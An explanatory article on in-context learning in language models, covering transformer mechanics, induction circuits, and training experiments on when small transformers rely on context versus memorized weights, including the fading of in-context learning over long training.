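# Learning dynamics and in-context learning in large language models

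## What in-context learning is and what there is to explain

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to improve at a task using information in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. A user who types ten English words with their French translations, and then an eleventh English word, will usually get its translation, even though nobody has retrained the model or told it to translate. The ability drew wide attention in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, and people now rely on it whenever they paste examples or a document into a chat window. Developers neither program it in nor specify it in the training objective, so researchers look for its origin in *learning dynamics*, which is how a model's behaviour and internals change during training.

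### How a language model trains

Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, the right answer is the token that actually comes next in the text. The *loss* at a position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives 0.

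Training lowers the average loss by *gradient descent*. A model's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. For each batch of text, the training program computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text in batches of 3.2 million tokens, which is about a hundred thousand updates (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*).

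A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model's weights saved during training, so a series of checkpoints lets researchers examine the same model at different points in training. A *seed* is the number that determines a run's random starting weights and, usually, the order of its data. Runs that differ only in their seed produce different models, and comparing them helps researchers separate what a training set-up reliably produces from what happened by chance in a single run. Both kinds of comparison require developers to release more than the final model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that public series of checkpoints have made systematic study possible. Their main example is Pythia, a family of models whose training text is also public.

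### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of the models in question are *transformers*. A transformer keeps one running vector, the *residual stream*, at each token position. The stream starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, and each part reads the stream and adds its result to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector $h$ after layer $\ell$ is

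$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Since every step is an addition, the final vector equals the embedding plus everything the layers added. This lets researchers work out what a single component contributed. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

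Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer consists of several *heads* that run in parallel; GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads in each. From the residual stream at every position, a head computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It compares the query at the current position $t$ with the key at each position $s$ up to and including $t$, and converts the matches into weights that sum to one:

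$$a_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then averages the values with these weights and adds the result, after one more matrix multiplication, to the stream at position $t$. Queries and keys settle where the information comes from, and values settle what moves. No head can draw on later positions, because during training those positions contain the answer.

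An MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division in which attention moves and combines information across positions, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve stored facts.

### What GPT-3 could do from a prompt

Before GPT-3, the standard way to adapt a language model to a particular task was to fine-tune it, which changes its weights through further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 without changing its weights. They gave it only an instruction (*zero-shot*), a single worked example (*one-shot*), or as many examples as fitted into its context window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100 (*few-shot*).

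One deliberately artificial test inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, so that "succession" became "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and GPT-3 had to recover the word. With an instruction alone, it succeeded 8.26% of the time. One example raised this to 45.4%, and a hundred examples raised it to 67.2%. Examples had very different effects on other tasks.

| GPT-3's accuracy (%) | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
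|---|---|---|---|
| Removing inserted symbols from a word | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Reversing the letters of a word | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The trivia row is a useful contrast with the first. No number of worked examples about other subjects can tell a model who wrote a given novel. It has to answer from associations that training stored in its weights, which is *in-weights learning*, and the examples can do little more than show what form an answer should take. In the symbol task most of the gain comes from the prompt. Many tasks draw on both sources, and the last two rows show that examples do not always help: the model never got the hang of reversing words, and on LAMBADA a single example left it worse off than none. (The wording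 of the zero-shot LAMBADA test also differed, so the number of examples was not the only change.)

Whether the model really *learns* anything in such cases has long been disputed. Brown and colleagues used their term for both learning a new task from scratch and recognising a pattern from training. They leaned towards learning for the word puzzles, since the model could rarely solve them zero-shot and such odd tasks are unlikely to occur in training text, though they could not confirm that. The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. A search of the training data found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition problems from the test, while few-shot accuracy was 80.2%, so GPT-3 was not looking up memorised sums. But it may well have acquired a *procedure* for addition during training, which the examples merely called up. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues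 (2022) at the company Anthropic call this "locating" an ability. The definition at the start of this section applies either way, since it requires only that performance improve because of the prompt.

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot results often widened with size. Later models far outperform GPT-3, but the puzzle is still why a model trained only to predict the next token can learn a task from examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues' partial answer is that ordinary documents sometimes repeat a small task, as in a column of sums or a list of translated words, so a model that picks up the pattern partway through predicts the rest better. This makes the ability unsurprising in hindsight, but it does not explain which internal mechanisms produce it or when in training they form.

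### Two measures that can disagree

Few-shot accuracy is one of the two usual measures of in-context learning. For example, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave models ten input-output pairs followed by a new input, and counted correct outputs on 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks.

The other measure needs no tasks. Later tokens in ordinary text are easier to predict than earlier ones because the model has more context to use. Olsson and colleagues took the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts, and called the result the *in-context learning score*. By the 50th token the language and type of document are usually clear, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token window they used. They say the choice was somewhat arbitrary but report that other positions lead to the same conclusions. Yin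 and Steinhardt reverse the subtraction, so that a higher number means more in-context learning, and call it the *token-loss difference*. If a model's loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

The subtraction removes whatever the model does equally well at every position. The measure is designed this way because a model that improves equally at every position has not become better at using context. A strong model and a weak one can therefore have the same score.

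The two measures depend on partly different skills. Names and phrases recur in ordinary text, so a model can lower its loss on late tokens a good deal just by repeating them. In many few-shot tasks, such as translation or giving antonyms, the right answer has not appeared in the prompt, so the model cannot produce it by copying an earlier token. Yin and Steinhardt found that the token-loss difference depends more on induction heads, which copy earlier tokens, while few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task. A claim that in-context learning appears or fades at a certain point in training therefore means little unless one knows which measure it is based on.

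### The induction circuit on one sentence

The best understood mechanism for in-context learning is the *induction circuit*, a pair of attention heads in different layers that together continue a repeated sequence. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described it in very small models. For example, suppose a model reads "Mira Voss chaired the meeting. Reporters later questioned Mira", where each name is a single token. Mira Voss is invented, so the model's weights hold no association between the two names. If the model predicts "Voss" next, it must have got the name from the context.

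The first member of the pair is a *previous-token head* in an early layer. Its queries and keys depend on position so that each token attends to the one just before it. At "Voss", the head attends to "Mira", reads that token's identity as its value, and writes it into the residual stream. The stream at that position now encodes both the current token, "Voss", and the previous one, "Mira". The head does the same at every other position, whether or not later computation uses the result.

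The *induction head* sits in a later layer and acts at the second "Mira". It forms its query from the identity of the current token and its keys from the information about preceding tokens that the first head wrote. The query for "Mira" therefore matches the key at "Voss", the one position whose stream records "Mira" as its predecessor, and most of the attention goes there. The head reads the identity "Voss" from that position and writes it into the stream at the second "Mira", in a direction that raises the logit for "Voss" as the next token.

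One head can't do this alone. If it matched the second "Mira" directly with the first, it would only bring back "Mira", because no information flows backwards from later positions and so the stream at the first "Mira" contains nothing about "Voss". The head needs to attend to the position after the match, which is "Voss". Before any attention has run, the stream there contains nothing about the tokens before it, so an earlier layer has to add that information.

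*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) makes this argument exact with a short proof from communication complexity, the study of how many bits must pass between two parties who each hold part of an input. The proof shows that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger to solve the task than a two-layer transformer, which needs only one head per layer. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states the limit in terms of text length: the size of a one-layer model must grow at least in proportion to the number of tokens. One layer can therefore solve the task in principle, but very inefficiently.

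Matching on one token is the simplest case. If a text mentions both "Dr Mira Voss" and "Aunt Mira Lund", "Mira" alone does not determine the surname, but the last two tokens do. Theorists call a head that matches the last $k$ tokens a $k$-th-order induction head, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to implement one for any $k$.

Researchers identify induction heads in a real model by their behaviour. Olsson and colleagues run the model on a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. During the second copy, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one in the first copy, and its output must raise that token's logit. Random tokens make the test strict because the model is unlikely to have memorised any pair of them as a common phrase. Yin and Steinhardt score the first condition from 0 to 1. They repeat a string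 of 50 random tokens, measure the share of a head's attention that goes to the right positions during the second copy, and average over 1,000 such strings. The scores form a continuum, so any list of a model's induction heads depends on a cut-off.

The circuit's role beyond literal copying is less certain. Olsson and colleagues proposed that in large models the same heads also complete approximate patterns. For example, a head might match a word with its counterpart in another language, then make the translation of whatever followed that counterpart more likely. They gave examples of heads that behave this way but could not prove the mechanism in general. In models with many layers, the process appears to involve many more components than two heads.

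### Concepts inside a model, and ways to find them

The induction circuit can copy a surname without the model representing surnames in general. Many other tasks require more than copying, and for those it matters what the model encodes about the words in its input. Barez and colleagues define a *concept* as a distinct unit of information that recurs across different contexts. It may be a familiar category, such as dogs or the colour red, or something people have no name for. The word "bank" can express either of two concepts, depending on the surrounding sentence.

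A *concept representation* is the pattern of activations by which a model encodes a concept. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text, and unlike the weights, they change with every input. Because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, researchers more often look for a direction in the residual stream than for a single neuron. If the vector $\phi$ is the direction for a concept and $h$ is the residual stream vector at some position, the product $\phi \cdot h$ estimates how strongly the concept is present there. Adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the stream should also push the model's output towards the concept. Researchers need this second test because a pattern can accompany a concept without affecting what the model does. Directions are an approximation that works for some concepts, but others seem to lie along curved surfaces. Even when one direction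 works, the model may also represent the same concept elsewhere.

*Ablation* means disabling part of a model to see what depends on it, either by setting the part's output to zero or by replacing that output with its average over many prompts. In the example above, ablating the previous-token head would leave the induction head with nothing to match. An ablation can show that an ability depends on a part at one checkpoint, but not that the ability developed because that part formed.

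*Activation patching* overwrites some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), if a patch from "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes the model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", the patched activation carried the information that separates the two answers.

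*Principal component analysis* finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Plotting the first two lets us view data with thousands of dimensions in only two. Olsson and colleagues used it to draw training runs as paths, placing each checkpoint according to its losses on 10,000 tokens. The method is useful for visualizing data, but the directions of greatest variation may not be the ones a model uses.

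### Three open questions

The first question is which properties of the data and of gradient descent lead a model to use its context, when answers stored in its weights would often work as well. The second is how models acquire concepts, in what order and how abruptly, and whether a representation can exist before the model's answers show it. The third is how much of this researchers can predict. The average loss of a large model follows smooth trends that researchers can extrapolate from smaller models, but individual abilities sometimes appear suddenly. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of these sudden appearances comes from researchers who already knew the outcome and searched saved checkpoints for signs of it.

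## Training experiments: when a model uses its context and when it uses memory

With ordinary text, researchers often cannot tell whether a model took an answer from its prompt or its weights. A model that writes "Paris" after being given an article about France could have done either. To separate the two, researchers train small transformers on artificial data, where they control every association the model can learn. They then test each model on sequences for which only one source contains the answer. Artificial data also lets them change one property of the data at a time and see which source the model comes to use.

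### Handwritten characters with fixed labels

Many of these experiments build on a design that Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained 12-layer transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 images of each. A training sequence contains eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the *query*, whose label the model must predict. The labels are numbers, and in the standard version each character keeps the same number throughout training.

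In some sequences, called *bursty*, the query's character appears three times among the eight labelled images. A second character also appears three times, so giving the most common label doesn't help. A model can solve a bursty sequence by finding a matching image and copying its label, which is in-context learning, or by recalling the label from its weights, which is in-weights learning. Both methods give the same answer. In the other sequences the characters are random, so the query's character is usually missing from the context and the model must recall the label from its weights. Bursty sequences are based on natural language, where words cluster. A surname, for example, may be rare overall but occur a dozen times in one article.

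Chan and colleagues then tested for each strategy separately. For in-context learning, they showed the model two characters it had never seen, randomly labelled 0 and 1, with four images of each. The query was another image of one of the two, so guessing would be right half the time. For in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the context. Guessing would be right about once in 1,600 attempts.

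In-context learning improved and in-weights learning weakened when a larger share of the sequences were bursty, and when the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800 with rotated and mirrored copies. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many characters. Models with 1,600 characters were slower to memorize them even after the same number of exposures to each, so seeing each character less often does not fully explain the weaker memorization. In-context learning also improved when each character had several possible labels, only one of which applied within any given sequence, and when the images of a character varied more. The effect of image variation surprised the researchers, because variation makes images harder to match as well as harder to memorize. It seems to have hampered memorizing more than matching.

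In all these runs, a model that did well on one test did badly on the other. Training on characters with skewed frequencies produced an exception. Word frequencies roughly follow *Zipf's law*, under which the probability of the item with frequency rank $x$ is proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0$ all items are equally common, and with $\alpha = 1$ the most common item appears twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth. At $\alpha = 0$ the models used only their context. With strong skew they memorized the most common characters and lost the ability to use context. At $\alpha = 1$, roughly the value for natural languages, they did both well, although they memorized only the common characters. Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may differ under other training conditions, so the match with language could be a coincidence.

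In-context learning depended on the architecture as well as the data. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and has no attention, never did better than chance on the in-context test, even with the same data, a similar number of weights and an extensive search over training settings.

These results show that a few properties of natural text are enough to produce in-context learning in a small transformer, but not how much each property contributes in a real language model. In a bursty sequence, the model can get the full answer from either its context or its weights, so the experiment shows only which strategy training favours when either would work. In real text, the model often has to use both. For example, it may use the context to tell that a paragraph is about a certain chemist, and its weights to recall what that chemist discovered.

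### The same effects in a much smaller network

A 12-layer transformer with an image encoder is hard to analyse, so Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, looked for the simplest system that behaves the same way. He replaced the images with random vectors, with a little noise added so that items of the same class differed slightly. His network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small MLP that predicts the label. More classes, more noise and more copies of the query's class in the context all favoured in-context learning over in-weights learning, and frequencies with $\alpha = 1$ again produced both kinds of learning.

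One result differed. Reddy's networks always ended up relying on their weights if any training sequences were non-bursty, whereas Chan and colleagues' models still learned in context when 10% were. Reddy expected the reliance on weights, because copying from the context cannot solve a sequence that contains no match. Chan and colleagues trained for only about half a million steps, and by then some of their models were already relying less on context and more on their weights.

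Early in training, the small network learned only that the answer is one of the labels in the context, and picked one of them at random. This raised its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8, because there are 32 possible labels and 8 in the context. Then accuracy jumped, and at the same moment an induction circuit appeared in the two attention layers. To check that this circuit was responsible, Reddy replaced both attention layers with a hand-built induction circuit that has only two adjustable numbers. One sets how strongly each token attends to the token before it, and the other sets how strongly the query attends to a match. Together with the MLP, this reduced model reproduced all the effects of the data. An induction circuit and a memorizing MLP that learn at the same time are therefore enough to produce the trade-off.

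### The memorizing and the generalizing predictor

In the character task, the in-weights strategy ignores the labelled images. In other tasks, memory and context are harder to separate, because a model can use the context to work out which of its memorized tasks it is facing. Researchers describe this case with two ideal predictors. The *memorizing predictor* is the best one under the assumption that the task is one of those seen in training, and the *generalizing predictor* is the best one under the assumption that the task comes from the wider family.

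Suppose that the training sequences are draws from two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%, and that each ball goes back before the next draw. A new sequence begins with two reds. The memorizing predictor assumes that they came from one of the two urns, each equally likely beforehand. The first urn gives two reds with probability 0.81 and the second with probability 0.04, so the first is the source with probability $0.81/0.85 \approx 0.95$. The probability that the third ball is red is then

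$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.2 \approx 0.87.$$

The generalizing predictor assumes only that every share of red balls in an urn is equally likely (a *uniform prior*). After $r$ reds in $n$ draws, the probability of another red is $(r+1)/(n+2)$, which here is $3/4 = 0.75$.

If the balls come from one of the two training urns, the memorizing predictor does better on average. If they come from a new urn with 50% red balls, it predicts badly. After 100 draws with 50 reds, it assigns nearly all its probability to the 20% urn, which fits the data less badly than the 90% urn, so it puts the chance of another red at 0.20. The generalizing predictor puts it at 0.50. Both predictors learn from the context, in the sense that their predictions change with the draws, but they start with different assumptions before the first draw.

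### The task-diversity threshold

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tests which predictor a transformer comes to resemble, using linear regression because both candidate predictors have exact formulas there. Each task is a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers. The model sees up to 16 examples $(x_j, y_j)$, where $x_j$ is a random vector and $y_j$ is $w \cdot x_j$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and at each point it must predict the next $y$. Before training, the researchers drew $M$ task vectors from a normal distribution, and every training sequence used one of them. The number $M$ is the *task diversity*.

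The memorizing predictor estimates $w$ as a weighted average of the $M$ training tasks, with more weight on tasks that fit the examples better:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits $w$ to the examples while pulling it slightly towards zero. If the rows of $X$ are the example vectors and $y$ lists their targets,

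$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

Because all training sequences come from the $M$ tasks, the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss for any $M$. A model that minimized its loss perfectly would therefore never generalize.

With up to about 64 tasks, the trained transformers matched the memorizing predictor and failed on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved gradually towards ridge regression. The researchers then gave each model more training sequences per task without adding any tasks. Below a *task-diversity threshold* of between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), this pushed the models towards memorizing. Above the threshold, it moved them closer to ridge regression, even though they were seeing the same tasks more often. In the standard run with $2^{15}$ tasks, the model saw each task about 4,000 times and still behaved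 as if any task were possible, although memorizing the tasks would have given a lower training loss. It also did better on new tasks than a version of the memorizing predictor that the researchers had smoothed by the best possible amount, so it was not relying on a blurred memory of the training tasks.

Models above the threshold might still have memorized their tasks with longer training. Raventós and colleagues tested this by training smaller models, whose threshold lies between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, for four times as long. The threshold did not move. With fewer than about a thousand tasks, the models approached ridge regression early on and then began to move away from it, at a training step that grew with the number of tasks $M$ roughly as $M^{0.47}$. With more tasks than that, they kept getting closer until training stopped. The researchers acknowledge that their runs were finite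 and lowered the learning rate over time, so a very late switch to memorizing remains possible.

The threshold depends on the task and the model. It roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of the task vector, reaching $2^{15}$ for vectors of 16 numbers and $2^{16}$ for vectors of 32. This is much slower than the growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible vectors, which is exponential in their length. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. Making the small models deeper or wider raised the threshold, but making the larger models wider had no effect on it.

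Counting tasks is only one way to measure diversity. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, used a different measure, also with linear functions, and again found a transition from a specialized solution to a general one. Researchers have no agreed way to divide text into tasks and count them, so the existence of a threshold is easier to apply to language models than any particular value for it.

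### A race between two kinds of learning

There are two natural explanations for a threshold. A network might run out of room to memorize, which leaves only the general solution, or it might have enough room but find the general solution before it finishes memorizing. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) tests these explanations on a network with one attention layer and an MLP. The data set has $K$ random items, each with one of two labels. Each sequence shows 100 labelled items and then repeats one of them without its label. The network memorized the labels when $K$ was far below about 10,000, and learned to find the repeated item in the context when $K$ was far above it.

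To analyse the change, they modelled the network as two independent parts whose outputs add up. The MLP sees only the query and memorizes its label, while the attention head finds the match and reads off the label there. Two numbers describe the head: $\beta$ is how sharply the query attends to the match, and $w$ is how much the retrieved label counts towards the answer. Early in training they change as

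$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of items in the context. The quantity $c_1$ is the average probability that the MLP still gives to the wrong label. It starts at about one half and falls as the MLP memorizes. ($c_2$ also depends on the MLP and stays between 0 and 1.)

Because of the factor $c_1$, the MLP and the attention head compete to reduce the loss. Each item that the MLP memorizes leaves less loss for the head to remove, so the head learns more slowly. If the MLP finishes memorizing first, $c_1$ reaches zero and the head stops improving before it works. If the head works first, it removes nearly all the loss, and the MLP then memorizes very slowly.

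The time the attention head needs is proportional to $N e^{-\beta_0}$, where $\beta_0$ is the random starting value of $\beta$. To measure memorization time, the researchers trained MLPs alone on 500 to 50,000 items. The MLPs could memorize all of these data sets, so the network still had enough capacity at the threshold of about 10,000 items. Memorization time grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$. Setting the two times equal predicts a threshold proportional to $N^{1/0.7}$, or $N^{1.43}$, and when the researchers trained full networks with contexts of different lengths, they measured an exponent of 1.41. Doubling the context length therefore multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. This is strong evidence for the race in this network, because the prediction came from measurements on MLPs that had no context.

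The theory also explains why networks near the threshold differ so much. Because $\beta_0$ appears in an exponent, small differences between seeds produce large differences in how long the attention head takes to learn. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 seeds near the threshold. Most either learned to use the context fairly early or hadn't learned to by the time training stopped, and few fell in between. An average over these runs would suggest a half-developed ability that hardly any of the networks has. The theory also applies when item frequencies are skewed. If rare items make up enough of the data, the MLP never finishes memorizing them, so $c_1$ never reaches zero and the attention head always learns to use the context eventually.

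Nguyen and Reddy do not rule out that a lack of room to memorize matters in other networks. Raventós and colleagues found that larger versions of their small models need more tasks before they generalize. Either explanation could account for this, since a larger model may have more room to memorize and may also memorize faster.

### In-context learning that fades

The strategy that wins this race may not stay in place if training continues. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, repeated the Omniglot experiment for up to 50 million steps, about a hundred times as long as the original. They used only bursty sequences, so the model could solve every sequence by copying from the context. In-context accuracy rose, peaked and then declined, while in-weights accuracy slowly increased. The training loss, the usual measure of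 progress, kept falling throughout and so did not reveal the change. This fading of in-context learning as training continues is called *transience*.

Depth had no consistent effect on in-context learning. More characters and more images per character both raised its peak, but the decline was gentler with more characters and steeper with more images per character. With 256,000 images in total, 12,800 characters with 20 images each preserved in-context learning much better than 1,600 characters with 160 images each. Zipf frequencies with $\alpha = 1$ delayed both the rise and the fall, and with $\alpha = 2$ in-context learning never appeared. When the researchers replaced the images with token embeddings from LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, in-context learning still faded in every case where it had emerged.

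In-context learning also fades in other tasks. Raventós and colleagues' models trained on few tasks approached ridge regression before they began memorizing. In *Surprising Deviations from Bayesian View in In-Context Learning*, Panwar and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on several families of functions. The transformers generalized to the full range of tasks, then "forgot" this as they fitted the training tasks more closely. *Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning* studies fading on sequences from Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Theorists have since derived a formula for when fading begins. Reddy, however, saw no fading in his small network. He suggests that larger networks slowly memorize a finite training set, whereas his data contained fresh noise in every sequence.

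The evidence on regularization, which means penalizing large weights, seems contradictory at first. Singh and colleagues (2023) found that a penalty on the squared weights made in-context learning last longer and possibly stopped the fading. Nguyen and Reddy's network, by contrast, lost in-context learning only when they penalized the attention head more heavily than the MLP. In their model, the loss after the head has learned its job is approximately

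$$c_3\, e^{-w} + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $c_3$ shrinks as the MLP memorizes. A large $w$ reduces the first term and increases the second. Once the MLP has memorized most of the items there is little left to reduce, so the penalty dominates and $w$ shrinks towards zero. A penalty on the whole network also holds back the weights that memorize, and the outcome may depend on which part it holds back more. That could reconcile the two findings, but separating the effects is difficult in a network with 12 layers.

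Singh and colleagues raised the possibility that developers who train small language models for a very long time, as many do to make them cheap to run, could lose in-context learning without noticing. The design of the experiment weakens that inference, because the networks could answer every training sequence from their weights and so could lose in-context learning without their loss rising. The text used to train language models regularly contains names, numbers and arguments that appear only in the current document. If a language model stopped using its context, its loss on those tokens would rise, and training would strengthen the ability again. Testing checkpoints of real language models could show whether some forms of in-context learning fade anyway.

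### Strategy coopetition in a two-layer model

The 2023 experiments did not establish exactly what replaces in-context learning, or why it appears at all if it eventually disappears with further training. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) answered both questions for a transformer small enough to inspect, with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Each sequence contains two labelled Omniglot images and a query, and one of the two images always shows the query's character. The data has 12,800 characters, each with a fixed label and 20 images.

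They followed training with four tests, which they call evaluators. Each breaks a different link between the context and what the model has memorized.

| Evaluator | What the two labelled images show | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | The query's character and another one, labelled 0 and 1 instead of with their usual labels | Copying the label of the matching image |
| In-weights | Two other characters with their own labels | Recalling the label with no help from the context |
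| Context-constrained | Two other characters, one of which carries the query's usual label | Recalling which of the labels present belongs to the query |
| Flip | The query's character and another one, with their usual labels swapped | Which strategy dominates: 1 for copying, 0 for recall |

For example, suppose character X has the label 24 in training and character Y has 25. On the flip test, the model sees X with 25 and Y with 24, and the query is X. The model answers 25 if it copies the label from the matching image and 24 if it relies on memory.

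Copying emerged early. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the model could use both copying and memory, with the balance shifting steadily toward memory, and by the end the flip score had dropped to 0. Surprisingly, even after the researchers extended the run to sixteen times its length, the model got only 0.08% right on the in-weights test, where guessing gives about 0.008%. On the context-constrained test it scored 98.7%, against 50% for guessing between the two labels. The model has therefore memorized which label belongs to which character, but it can produce that label only if the label is somewhere in the context. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid strategy *context-constrained in-weights learning*.

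In the last step of both strategies, a second-layer head at the query attends to one of the two labels and copies it to the output. The strategies differ in what the first layer writes at the label's position. In-context learning uses an ordinary induction circuit, in which the first layer writes the image that came just before the label. In the hybrid strategy, the first-layer heads at the label's position attend to the label itself. The researchers believe these heads turn the label into something like a typical image of its character, which the query can then match regardless of which image is next to the label, but they could not confirm this directly.

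The researchers found evidence for the division of labour by combining weights from different checkpoints of the same training run. First, they put the second layer and the output matrix from the end of training into each earlier checkpoint. After the initial phase of learning, this hardly changed any of the scores, so the second layer had already reached its final function while the model still relied on in-context learning. They then fixed the first layer at one checkpoint and took the rest of the model from later ones. The balance between the strategies stayed as it was at the first layer's checkpoint. So the switch happens in the first layer, where heads stop attending to the previous token and start attending to the current one. This is stronger evidence than attention patterns alone, because the researchers changed the weights and observed the effect on the answers.

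The shared second layer also explains why in-context learning appears at all. The researchers trained a new network on data with random labels in every sequence, so only copying could work. The network still took a long time to start learning to copy. When they gave it the finished second layer from the ordinary run and kept that layer fixed, it learned copying quickly.

That layer came from a model that had once used in-context learning, so it might have kept something from then. To rule this out, the researchers trained another network on data that only the hybrid strategy can solve. Second layers from the middle of that run, between roughly 10 million and 32 million sequences, still made copying learnable. Earlier and later ones did not, presumably because the earlier ones were unfinished and the later ones too specialized. The hybrid strategy can develop without in-context learning. When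 the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but the hybrid strategy developed on nearly its usual schedule.

The strategies also interfere with each other. When the researchers switched the network trained only on hybrid data to ordinary bursty data, in-context learning appeared briefly if they switched early and not at all if they switched late. *Coopetition*, a game theory term for cooperation between rivals, describes how the strategies interact. In-context learning appears because it is useful, quick to learn and close to the path towards the hybrid strategy, and then it loses the competition for the first layer. Competition for a shared layer is an addition to Nguyen and Reddy's account, in which the two parts are separate and affect each other only through the loss.

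### Data and designs that keep in-context learning

Singh and colleagues (2025) condensed this explanation into a toy model with four vectors that gradient descent adjusts towards targets, marked with stars:

$$L = \big(\|a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \mu\big)\,\|d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \alpha\,\|a\otimes d\|^2.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only once the model has learned all three of its parts. The vector $a$ stands for the first layer's role in copying and $d$ for its role in the hybrid strategy, while both strategies share $b$ and $c$. Because $a$ is much shorter than $d$, the model learns copying sooner. The last term, with strength $\alpha$, penalizes having both $a$ and $d$. The number $\mu$ puts copying at a small disadvantage, because perfect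 copying alone cannot bring the loss to zero when $\mu$ is above zero. In simulations, copying emerged and then faded with $\mu = 0.1$, but it emerged and stayed with $\mu = 0$.

The researchers chose this formula to reproduce behaviour they had already seen, so the match by itself proves little. But the formula suggested a new experiment. If copying fades because of a slight disadvantage, changing the data to remove that disadvantage should make it last. In the Omniglot task, copying requires the model to match two different drawings of one character, whereas the hybrid strategy compares the query with a label that never varies. So the researchers made the matching image in the context identical to the query, while keeping all 20 drawings of each character in the data set. In-context learning then lasted until the end of training. In the 12-layer set-up from 2023, where in-context learning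 had originally begun to decline, it showed no sign of declining when they made the same change.

Text resembles this modified task in one respect, because a repeated name usually consists of exactly the same tokens each time. But some features of the two-layer result may be specific to its design. Different seeds changed only the timing, whereas the effect required the network to encode positions by learning a separate vector for each. With MLPs added and only five images per character, in-context learning faded and later came back, so it is hard to say where training would finally settle.

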